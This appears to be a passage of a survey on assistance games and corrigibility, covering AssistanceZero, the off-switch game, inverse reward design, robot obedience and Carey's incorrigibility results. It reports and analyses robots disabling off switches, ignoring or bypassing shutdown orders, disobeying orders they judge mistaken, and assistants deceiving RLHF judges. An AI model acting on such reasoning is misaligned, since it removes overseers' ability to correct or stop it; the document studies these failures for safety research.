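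In their simulated kitchen, a person wants soup while the robot believes they want salad. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that takes this at face value sticks with salad. The pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. With four possible recipes, the simulated teams cooked the right meal this often:

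| Simulated person | Expert person, literal robot | Teaching person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Each robot in this table had a partner who behaved as the robot assumed. Even then, the two have to share a convention. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, matching the colours seems obvious, but a team that consistently swapped them would do just as well. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the salient convention, but their method doesn't represent how people do so.

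### Which mistake costs more

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it (pedagogic) or just doing the task (literal). *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines which wrong assumption does more damage. In the paper's example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

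Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or a third, while a robot that expects teaching lowers it to zero. The literal robot has learned too little if the person was teaching, but the robot that expects teaching has ruled out something that may well be true if the person was only walking.

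Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the cheaper one. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that the two share:

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first step holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching person. The second holds because, by definition, a teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

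They then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either harmless or lost the participant 2 points a step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half the participants earned points only for themselves. The others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would get the learner's points as a bonus. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the right reward function slightly more often than the pragmatic robot, though the difference was not significant.

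Part of the reason is that people vary. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

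Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at revealing what they want. Two goals produce three actions, of which the first and third each point to a single goal and the second is ambiguous. One model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that its rival does, mainly because it gets the frequency of the third action right. That action identifies the goal under either model, so the extra accuracy is no use to the robot. The rival is better on the ambiguous action, and gives the true goals a combined probability of 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper misprints the first of these figures, but its own tables give 0.148.)

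Milli and Dragan suggest it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach. Lazarski and Fisac replied in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) that a literal robot can be impossible to teach. Suppose a person and a robot are building with blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2.

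Someone working alone on the wide shape has to place a block at the side, while someone working on the tall shape could start at the side or on top. When a literal robot sees the person place a block at the side, it raises the probability of the wide shape from a fifth to a third. It still rates the tall shape as more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the person puts theirs on top instead, the robot rules out the wide shape and adds a block at the side. They end up with the tall shape whatever the person does, and the same happens whenever the wide shape's starting probability is below a third.

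A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put a block on top, because that would have made the goal clear. It therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They leave to future work games where one action has to stand for several goals.

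They also argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. We can check this in their game by supposing that one person in five wants the wide shape and the rest want the tall one. With people who teach, the pragmatic robot gets everyone's shape right. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80 per cent of the time whether people teach or not. With people who don't teach, the pragmatic robot is right only 60 per cent of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. This matches Milli and Dragan's ranking. But only the pragmatic robot can ever build the wide shape, and a person it has misread once can learn the signal.

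In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how a human and an assistant could learn to work together over many rounds when the goal may change between rounds. They give efficient algorithms for both players under which the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The guarantee assumes that the human follows the algorithm too and that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which it does not in the original game.

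### A builder's assistant in Minecraft

Nearly all the games so far have a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person sees the blueprint. The site has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, counting air. Every block that either of them correctly places or removes earns both a point, and every mistake loses a point. The houses came from a collection people had designed in Minecraft, and the researchers held some out for testing.

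Most of those 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements look nothing like a house, which makes it possible for an assistant to help without being told the goal. It can dig out the foundation as soon as the person has outlined it, but it needs to know much more before it can help with the decorations.

The researchers fixed a model of the human and looked for the assistant's best response to it, rather than for the best pair of policies. This again leaves one decision-maker facing a hidden state. They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common "model-free" method, which learns by trial and error without predicting what will happen next. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

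AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search relies on knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth, and here both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with four outputs:

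- which actions look promising for the assistant;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- what the person will probably do next.

The search tries out a promising action, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses:

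r̂(h, u_H, u_R) = Σ_θ r(x, u_H, u_R; θ) · p(θ | h)

where h is everything that has happened so far. If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a position should hold brick, placing a brick there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40 per cent it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person has revealed more. After many such trials, the assistant favours the actions that the search explored most. The network then trains on the results, including the true blueprint, which the training software knows.

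The first comparison used houses from the test set and a simulated person who imitated recorded players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO was rewarded only for the assistant's own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

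AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its lead doesn't come from extra computation during the game. When they removed the network's memory, the assistant contributed nothing. This fits the theory, because a helper that can't remember what the person has done has little evidence about the goal.

### Which simulated person to practise with

The Overcooked experiments showed that an assistant can only be as good a partner as its model of the person allows. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Two learned to build houses efficiently through reinforcement learning, and one of them was roughly a noisily rational builder. Three learned to imitate people from recordings of five players, 18 sessions in all. The other three used a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from an imitation network's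 estimate of what a person would do. The table shows some of these models. Prediction error was measured on people building alone, and it is lower when the model gave more probability to the actions they took.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly noisily rational) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
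| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated until it fell far behind people in building. Only piKL both built at close to human speed and predicted people's actions well, and assistants trained with the piKL models generally also worked best with the other simulated people. This is strong evidence against relying on the noisily rational formula alone in a task this complicated, though piKL still has to be given the person's building goal.

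The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-based assistants. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other had further training to copy an experienced player who played the assistant in half of the recorded sessions. With the piKL builder, each saved only 4 or 5 of about 245 human actions, while AssistanceZero saved around 65. The second imitator had just nine sessions to learn from, so the result doesn't show what imitation could achieve with plenty of data.

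In the final test, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

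Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to correction. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The programmers had not written a rule for this. Breaking a block is evidence about the blueprint, and the network had learned that walls tend to be the same height all the way along.

### Against training on ratings

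Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language-model assistants. In RLHF, people judge a model's responses, and the model learns to produce responses they would prefer. The researchers object that a model can win approval by fooling the person who judges it, and that RLHF usually scores one response at a time, which gives the model little reason to ask a question now in order to give a better answer later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person got what they wanted, so deceiving them doesn't increase the reward, but asking a well-chosen question can.

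They suggest how to apply this to language models. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so that the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

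The Minecraft experiments do not test this argument, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not run an RLHF assistant. They reasoned that nobody could sensibly judge single moves such as a step to the left. Their method outperformed imitation, which is only the first stage of the usual training.

The Minecraft assistant also had an advantage in training, because the software could check every block against a blueprint. A chatbot would not have this advantage, since few real requests come with a blueprint. If a language model does the judging instead, the assistant again has an incentive to deceive and may learn to fool the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues say only that this incentive would be weaker, since the judge knows the task and is as capable as the assistant.

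Simulated users are another weak point. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that language models are unrealistically cooperative when asked to play users, and that they rarely end a conversation. It also notes that real people seldom state everything they want at the start, and instead reveal it over several turns. An assistant that had practised with simulated users would look better in testing than it was.

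Several groups have since trained assistants in roughly this way. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a simulated user spends up to five turns pursuing a goal taken from a real conversation, and the goal is given to the judge but not to the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that small assistants satisfied more items on task checklists, and training took much less computation, when the simulated user, rather than a separate judge, provided the reward. The saving in computation depends on a simulated user that rarely rewards an assistant for only appearing to help.

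### Asking or acting

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues apply the assistance game to a language model without further training. They point out that solvers like AssistanceZero can't handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answers and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble to the user.

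Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong response, and doing so subtracts only 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.95, so the assistant should act without asking. In REVOIR, information counts only for how much it improves the result, whereas Sadigh's car was rewarded for any drop in uncertainty.

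In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification the more they reasoned. A language model played the user throughout. It differed from the user model inside REVOIR, so REVOIR could not succeed just by predicting itself.

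### Goals outside the game

Every version of the game assumes that the person's goal is somewhere in Θ. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, with an imagined AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but no answer would stop it making paperclips. The missing kettle is a smaller example of the same problem. Uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off, but only if the possibilities it considers include the person's actual goal.

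*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and doubts that there is a θ to find. It credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches, but draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. If Berlin was right, a person torn between such values has no single reward function, and a robot that keeps narrowing its estimate will become confident about something that doesn't exist. The objection has little force when the goal is a house with a blueprint, but much more when someone asks for help choosing between a career and caring for a parent. People's values can also change while the robot is learning them, and the standard game holds θ fixed.

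The game also has only one human. When a robot serves several people who want different things, each may gain by misleading it about how much they care. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a case where people first choose among options for themselves while the robot watches, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. People have less incentive to mislead the robot this way than through a questionnaire, because they would have to pick options they like less and live with the results.

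## A robot that can be switched off

If a robot has misread what a person wants, the person needs to be able to stop it. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might control intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stuart Russell worries that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent this, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, a machine would have this reason once it worked out that it can't finish its task while it is off.

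Nate Soares and others had tried to make a robot accept shutdown by adding a term to its objective. At best, this left the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found that uncertainty about the person's reward can give the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

### Acting, stopping or asking

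The game is a very short assistance game, so the robot wants whatever the person wants but doesn't know what that is. The robot is considering one action, worth U to the person. It can carry out the action without giving the person a chance to object, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting them gone, which would make the action worth +10, and 0.4 to the owner wanting to keep them, which would make it worth −10. Assume for now that the owner never makes a mistake.

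| Robot's choice | Owner wants them gone (0.6) | Owner wants to keep them (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the owner presses the switch only when the action would be bad. The robot loses nothing by being stopped in those cases, since it wants what the owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best choice is

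Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result is a special case of the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

A robot that is certain of its objective gets no such benefit. If it is sure the papers should go, throwing them out is worth 10 and waiting is worth at most 10, so it has no reason to prefer waiting. If there is any chance that the owner will stop it by mistake, it does better to disable the switch.

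### When the person can make mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p. The robot gets +10 with probability 0.6(1 − p) and −10 with probability 0.4p, so waiting is worth 6 − 10p. Waiting is better than throwing the papers out only if p is below 0.4.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot thinks the action is right with probability q, above one half, acting is worth 10(2q − 1) and waiting is worth 10(q − p), so waiting is better only when p is less than 1 − q. When both kinds of wrong decision are equally serious, the robot therefore lets the person decide only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At q = 0.95, it will ignore anyone who errs more than one time in 20.

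People would sometimes want a robot that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

They model ordinary mistakes with the noisily rational formula, which gives the probability that the person allows the action as 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (Their paper defines β the other way round, with 0 meaning perfectly rational.) At β = 0.1, the owner misjudges the papers 27 per cent of the time, and waiting is still worth 3.3. If the stakes were +1 and −1 instead, the owner would be wrong 48 per cent of the time, and the robot would go ahead because waiting would be worth 0.125 and acting 0.2. The robot defers on important matters and acts alone on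 trivial ones, but only because people in this model judge more reliably when more is at stake. Real people may judge less reliably when the stakes are high, for example if they are frightened and have two seconds to decide.

Two later papers restate the game in standard game-theoretic form. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance sets the value of the action, and only the person learns it. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies this, much like the example, so that chance decides only whether the person prefers the action to shutdown and whether they will choose rationally.

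The basic result also assumes that asking doesn't inconvenience the person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits this point to earlier work by Freedman and Gleave. The assumption matters most when the robot is nearly sure that its action is good. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 2, and the person never errs. With a standard deviation of 10, the robot gains 3.07 by asking. With a standard deviation of 1, it gains less than 0.01, so even a tiny inconvenience to the person would lead it to act without asking.

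Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the actual noise. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. If a robot treats everything it knows about its owner as unreliable, it can't work out which chore is worth proposing, even though it can still ask permission.

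The person is also the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could instead disable the switch, read the owner's letters, and judge the papers with a 5 per cent chance of error, that would be worth 5.5, compared with 5 for asking an owner who errs 10 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a separate condition for deference, along with the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

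### Where useful uncertainty can come from

In the original game the robot starts out uncertain. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), the uncertainty comes from learning. A person compares several pairs of risottos with different amounts of butter and tells the robot which they prefer in each pair. The robot uses these answers to estimate how much they would like every other amount, then decides whether to make a new recipe, defer to the person or do nothing. Benavoli and colleagues again find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. They also show that the person has no incentive to lie about those preferences.

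A robot that learns from comparisons becomes more confident as it sees more of them, so it has less reason to defer. This is harmless if it is learning the right thing, but dangerous if it becomes confident about situations its data didn't cover, which can easily happen when a designer writes the reward function.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She expects grass and dirt, and tests the robot on those. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive straight in.

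The proposed method applies the noisily rational formula to the designer:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

β measures how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards. The formula covers only the training environment. There was no lava in training, so the function Alice wrote would work well there whether her true reward penalises lava or ignores it. The robot therefore can't tell which she meant, and it doesn't treat her leaving lava out as approval.

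To approximate the calculation, the robot can work out how it would behave in training under the written reward. It then treats this behaviour as if someone had demonstrated it β times and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the rewards the robot considers can differ from those the designer could have written, so they can include preferences that Alice had no way to express.

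A robot can be uncertain about the reward for crossing lava and still cross it. Suppose every step subtracts 1 from the reward. A short route takes six steps and crosses one square of lava, while the way round takes ten steps. The robot thinks crossing lava is equally likely to add 10, change nothing or subtract 10. On average the short route scores −6 and the long one −10, so a robot that maximises its average reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the path with the best worst case. The worst case is −16 for the short route and −10 for the long one, so the robot goes round.

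The experiments used simulated grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simpler version, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava. It entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but not in the test, where one of them gave similar readings for lava and the target. The literal robot could mistake these lava squares for the target. The other robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that matched on both.

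In a harder version, the robot had no reading for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The researchers fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and the target. The robot still generally avoided lava, because many reward functions that fitted the training data equally well penalised it. Both robots did worse when software first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot planned using that label.

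These results show that a robot can be cautious about dangers that nobody listed for it. But the designer in these experiments was simulated, and the rewards were simple weighted sums. A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Combined with the off-switch game, the method would give a robot a strong reason to check with Alice about lava but little reason to interrupt her about grass.

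### When disobedience serves the person better

The off-switch game has only one decision, but a robot that takes orders every day can learn from all of them and may come to know a person's preferences better than any single order reveals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person isn't, the robot does better by inferring what they want from their orders and sometimes disobeying.

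Suppose someone always prefers either tea or coffee, and orders the right one 80 per cent of the time. After eight orders for coffee and two for tea, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that they prefer coffee. If they then order tea, the odds drop to 1,024 to 1, and the robot still brings coffee. It will almost always be right, while a robot that always obeyed would be right 80 per cent of the time.

In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that as the robot learned, it obeyed less and its advantage over a blindly obedient robot grew. Eventually it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The robot took longer to learn what people wanted if they made more mistakes, but those people gained more from its independence in the long run.

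Most people would still be right to find the coffee robot alarming. The person may like coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. If the robot has no feature for the time of day, it will treat every evening order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features, like the robot arm that couldn't represent distance from a person, disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than if they had obeyed blindly. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones, so it is safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

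A robot that acts on the single set of preferences that best explains a person's orders chooses the same actions whatever value of β it assumes, because changing β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor. It also follows the person's first order if any other robot that infers preferences would. The theoretically best robot has neither property, so Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may prefer the cruder one.

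They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking its own model. After a single order, the crude robot's estimate should nearly always agree with that order. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Suppose a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, but its model can only represent faster as better or faster as worse. No weight on speed makes medium the single best choice, so an order to drive at medium speed reveals the problem. In simulations with ten trial orders, the check improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others.

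The check would not help the tea drinker. Each order for tea, taken alone, looks like a preference for tea, so it always matches the robot's estimate. The robot goes wrong only when it combines the morning and evening orders.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) also argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. They add that human operators should not always accept a refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too. Someone therefore has to be able to overrule a robot that disobeys, which again raises the question of whether the robot will allow it.

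### Errors that remove the reason to defer

In the off-switch game, the robot's deference depends on its beliefs being roughly accurate. Suppose the robot with the papers wrongly believes there is a 99 per cent chance that they should be thrown out, when the correct figure is 60 per cent, and the owner errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot values acting at 9.8 and waiting at 9.4, so it throws the papers out. At the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

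Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can have the same effect even when the robot is uncertain. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another name for assistance games. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

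The faulty robot is as unsure about θ as the others, but its uncertainty doesn't help because it rates the risky action above the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1. Nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the result is −50, which takes 2.5 off the average. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would still be negative.

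An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to respond, because it treats an order to shut down as more evidence about θ and carries on.

Supporters of the off-switch game could reply that the robot should also have been uncertain about the sign. It could then have taken the order as evidence of a mistake in its code. Carey answers that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values. Designers have to use shortcuts, any of which could contain an error nobody anticipated. An off switch is most useful when the rest of the system has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest being right.

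Carey makes a similar objection to the trial period. Suppose the robot's software gives a good action and a bad one the same name, so the robot can't tell them apart. During the trial the person always orders the good action, and the robot predicts every order correctly. It passes the check, starts acting on its own and always performs the bad action.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

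Garber and colleagues found that a robot may have a reason not to defer even if its model is correct and the person is perfectly rational. In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the robot and the person may each know something the other doesn't.

In one example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

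| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Someone with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and someone with version 2.0 should agree, because it would be worth 2 on average. Over all four cases, always asking is worth an average of 1.

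The pair do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The person then knows that any question concerns the new code, so they agree only if they have version 2.0. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Asking every time would make the questions less informative.

The assistant could solve this by telling the person which code it has. The person would then always make the right choice, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. They also prove that if either party already knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely make all the decisions.

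Partly improving what the person knows or what the assistant can communicate can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the assistant does best by asking about only one of the two kinds of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person gets to decide half as often. In other examples, allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. Making the assistant less informed can also make it defer less.

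This can matter even though the assistant is, by definition, doing what gives the person the highest payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything the person cares about, which might include having a say in what happens on their own computer. Their examples are small and constructed to prove that such effects exist, and they leave open how often the effects would occur in practice. But an advanced AI system is likely to know a great deal that its users don't, and to be unable to explain all of it before every decision.

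### Building deference in

Programmers could instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order whether or not it sees a reason to. In Carey's game with the sign error, the person could then order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. The faulty robot expects a large reward from the risky action, so it will take a route that bypasses the switch. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but if the reward is large enough, the robot shuts itself down even when it is working properly. Another option is to give it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on. Small differences then determine whether it avoids the switch. It won't if doing so is slightly inconvenient, but it will if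 it could gain a little by reusing the switch's parts.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of its other software is wrong. He thinks an assistance game could include such a module, but doesn't show how to build one.

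*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses part of this problem by proving that, in an adapted version of Garber's game, a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the system lets people correct it or turn it off. Its definitions cover whether the off switch still works, whether the assistant is truthful and whether its actions are reversible. The proof answers Garber's objection more directly than it answers Carey's, because it applies only to a system that has those utility functions.

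Developers could also try to train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to reward a system for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, in the hope that deferring becomes a stable habit. Developers wouldn't need to write a correct prior over human values. But the training would cover only the situations they thought of, and the habit might fail in a new one, as Alice's reward function failed at the lava.

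## When a robot changes how its partner acts and what they want

Most of the robots described so far have treated a person's habits and goals as facts to discover. But people change in response to a robot, and a robot that can predict the change can plan for it, as Sadigh's car did when it merged. Whether that is welcome depends on whose interests the plan serves and whether it changes only what people do or also what they want.

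Handing someone a mug is a mild case. Dragan, Aaron Bestick and Ruzena Bajcsy built the robot that allows for people's short-sighted choice of grip. In their model, the person chooses the grip

u_H*(u_R) = arg max over u_H of r(x, u_R, u_H)

where u_R is the way the robot holds the object and r counts only the person's discomfort at the handover, as a negative reward. The robot then plans as Sadigh's car did, choosing the hold whose predicted response scores best. Its score also counts the discomfort of putting the object down.

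Suppose the robot holds a mug by the handle. The person can grip the rim, which causes a discomfort of 1 now and 6 at the shelf, or the side, which causes 2 now and 1 at the shelf. A short-sighted person grips the rim, for a total of 7. If the robot's hand covers the rim, the person has to grip the side, for a total of 3. A robot that expected people to think ahead would have no reason to prefer either hold, because a far-sighted person would grip the side both times. In simulation and in a user study, the robot steered people towards better grips.

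The discomfort is the person's own, so they and the robot have no conflict. But the robot takes away an option based on a formula for comfort that the researchers wrote themselves. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues worried that the formula might be wrong even for an average person, and especially for someone whose movement is limited by age, injury or disability. They had the robot use the noisily rational model to learn each person's formula from how that person took objects.

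The robot learns by comparing the posture a person chooses with the others its hold allows, so it learns nothing from a hold that allows only one. The researchers compared a robot that offered the hold it believed most comfortable with one that offered the hold it expected to learn the most from. In simulations with a two-jointed arm, the second robot learned faster but made people somewhat less comfortable along the way. The first never accurately estimated how much each joint mattered.

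### Guiding a partner or giving in

A robot and a person may also prefer different ways of doing a job. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and HERB, the robot from the legibility experiments, carrying a table out of a room. The team does better if HERB faces the door, because its sensor points forwards. The person doesn't know this and may want HERB to face the other way. If HERB learns and follows their preference, the team keeps using the worse method. If HERB insists on facing the door, the person may stop trusting it.

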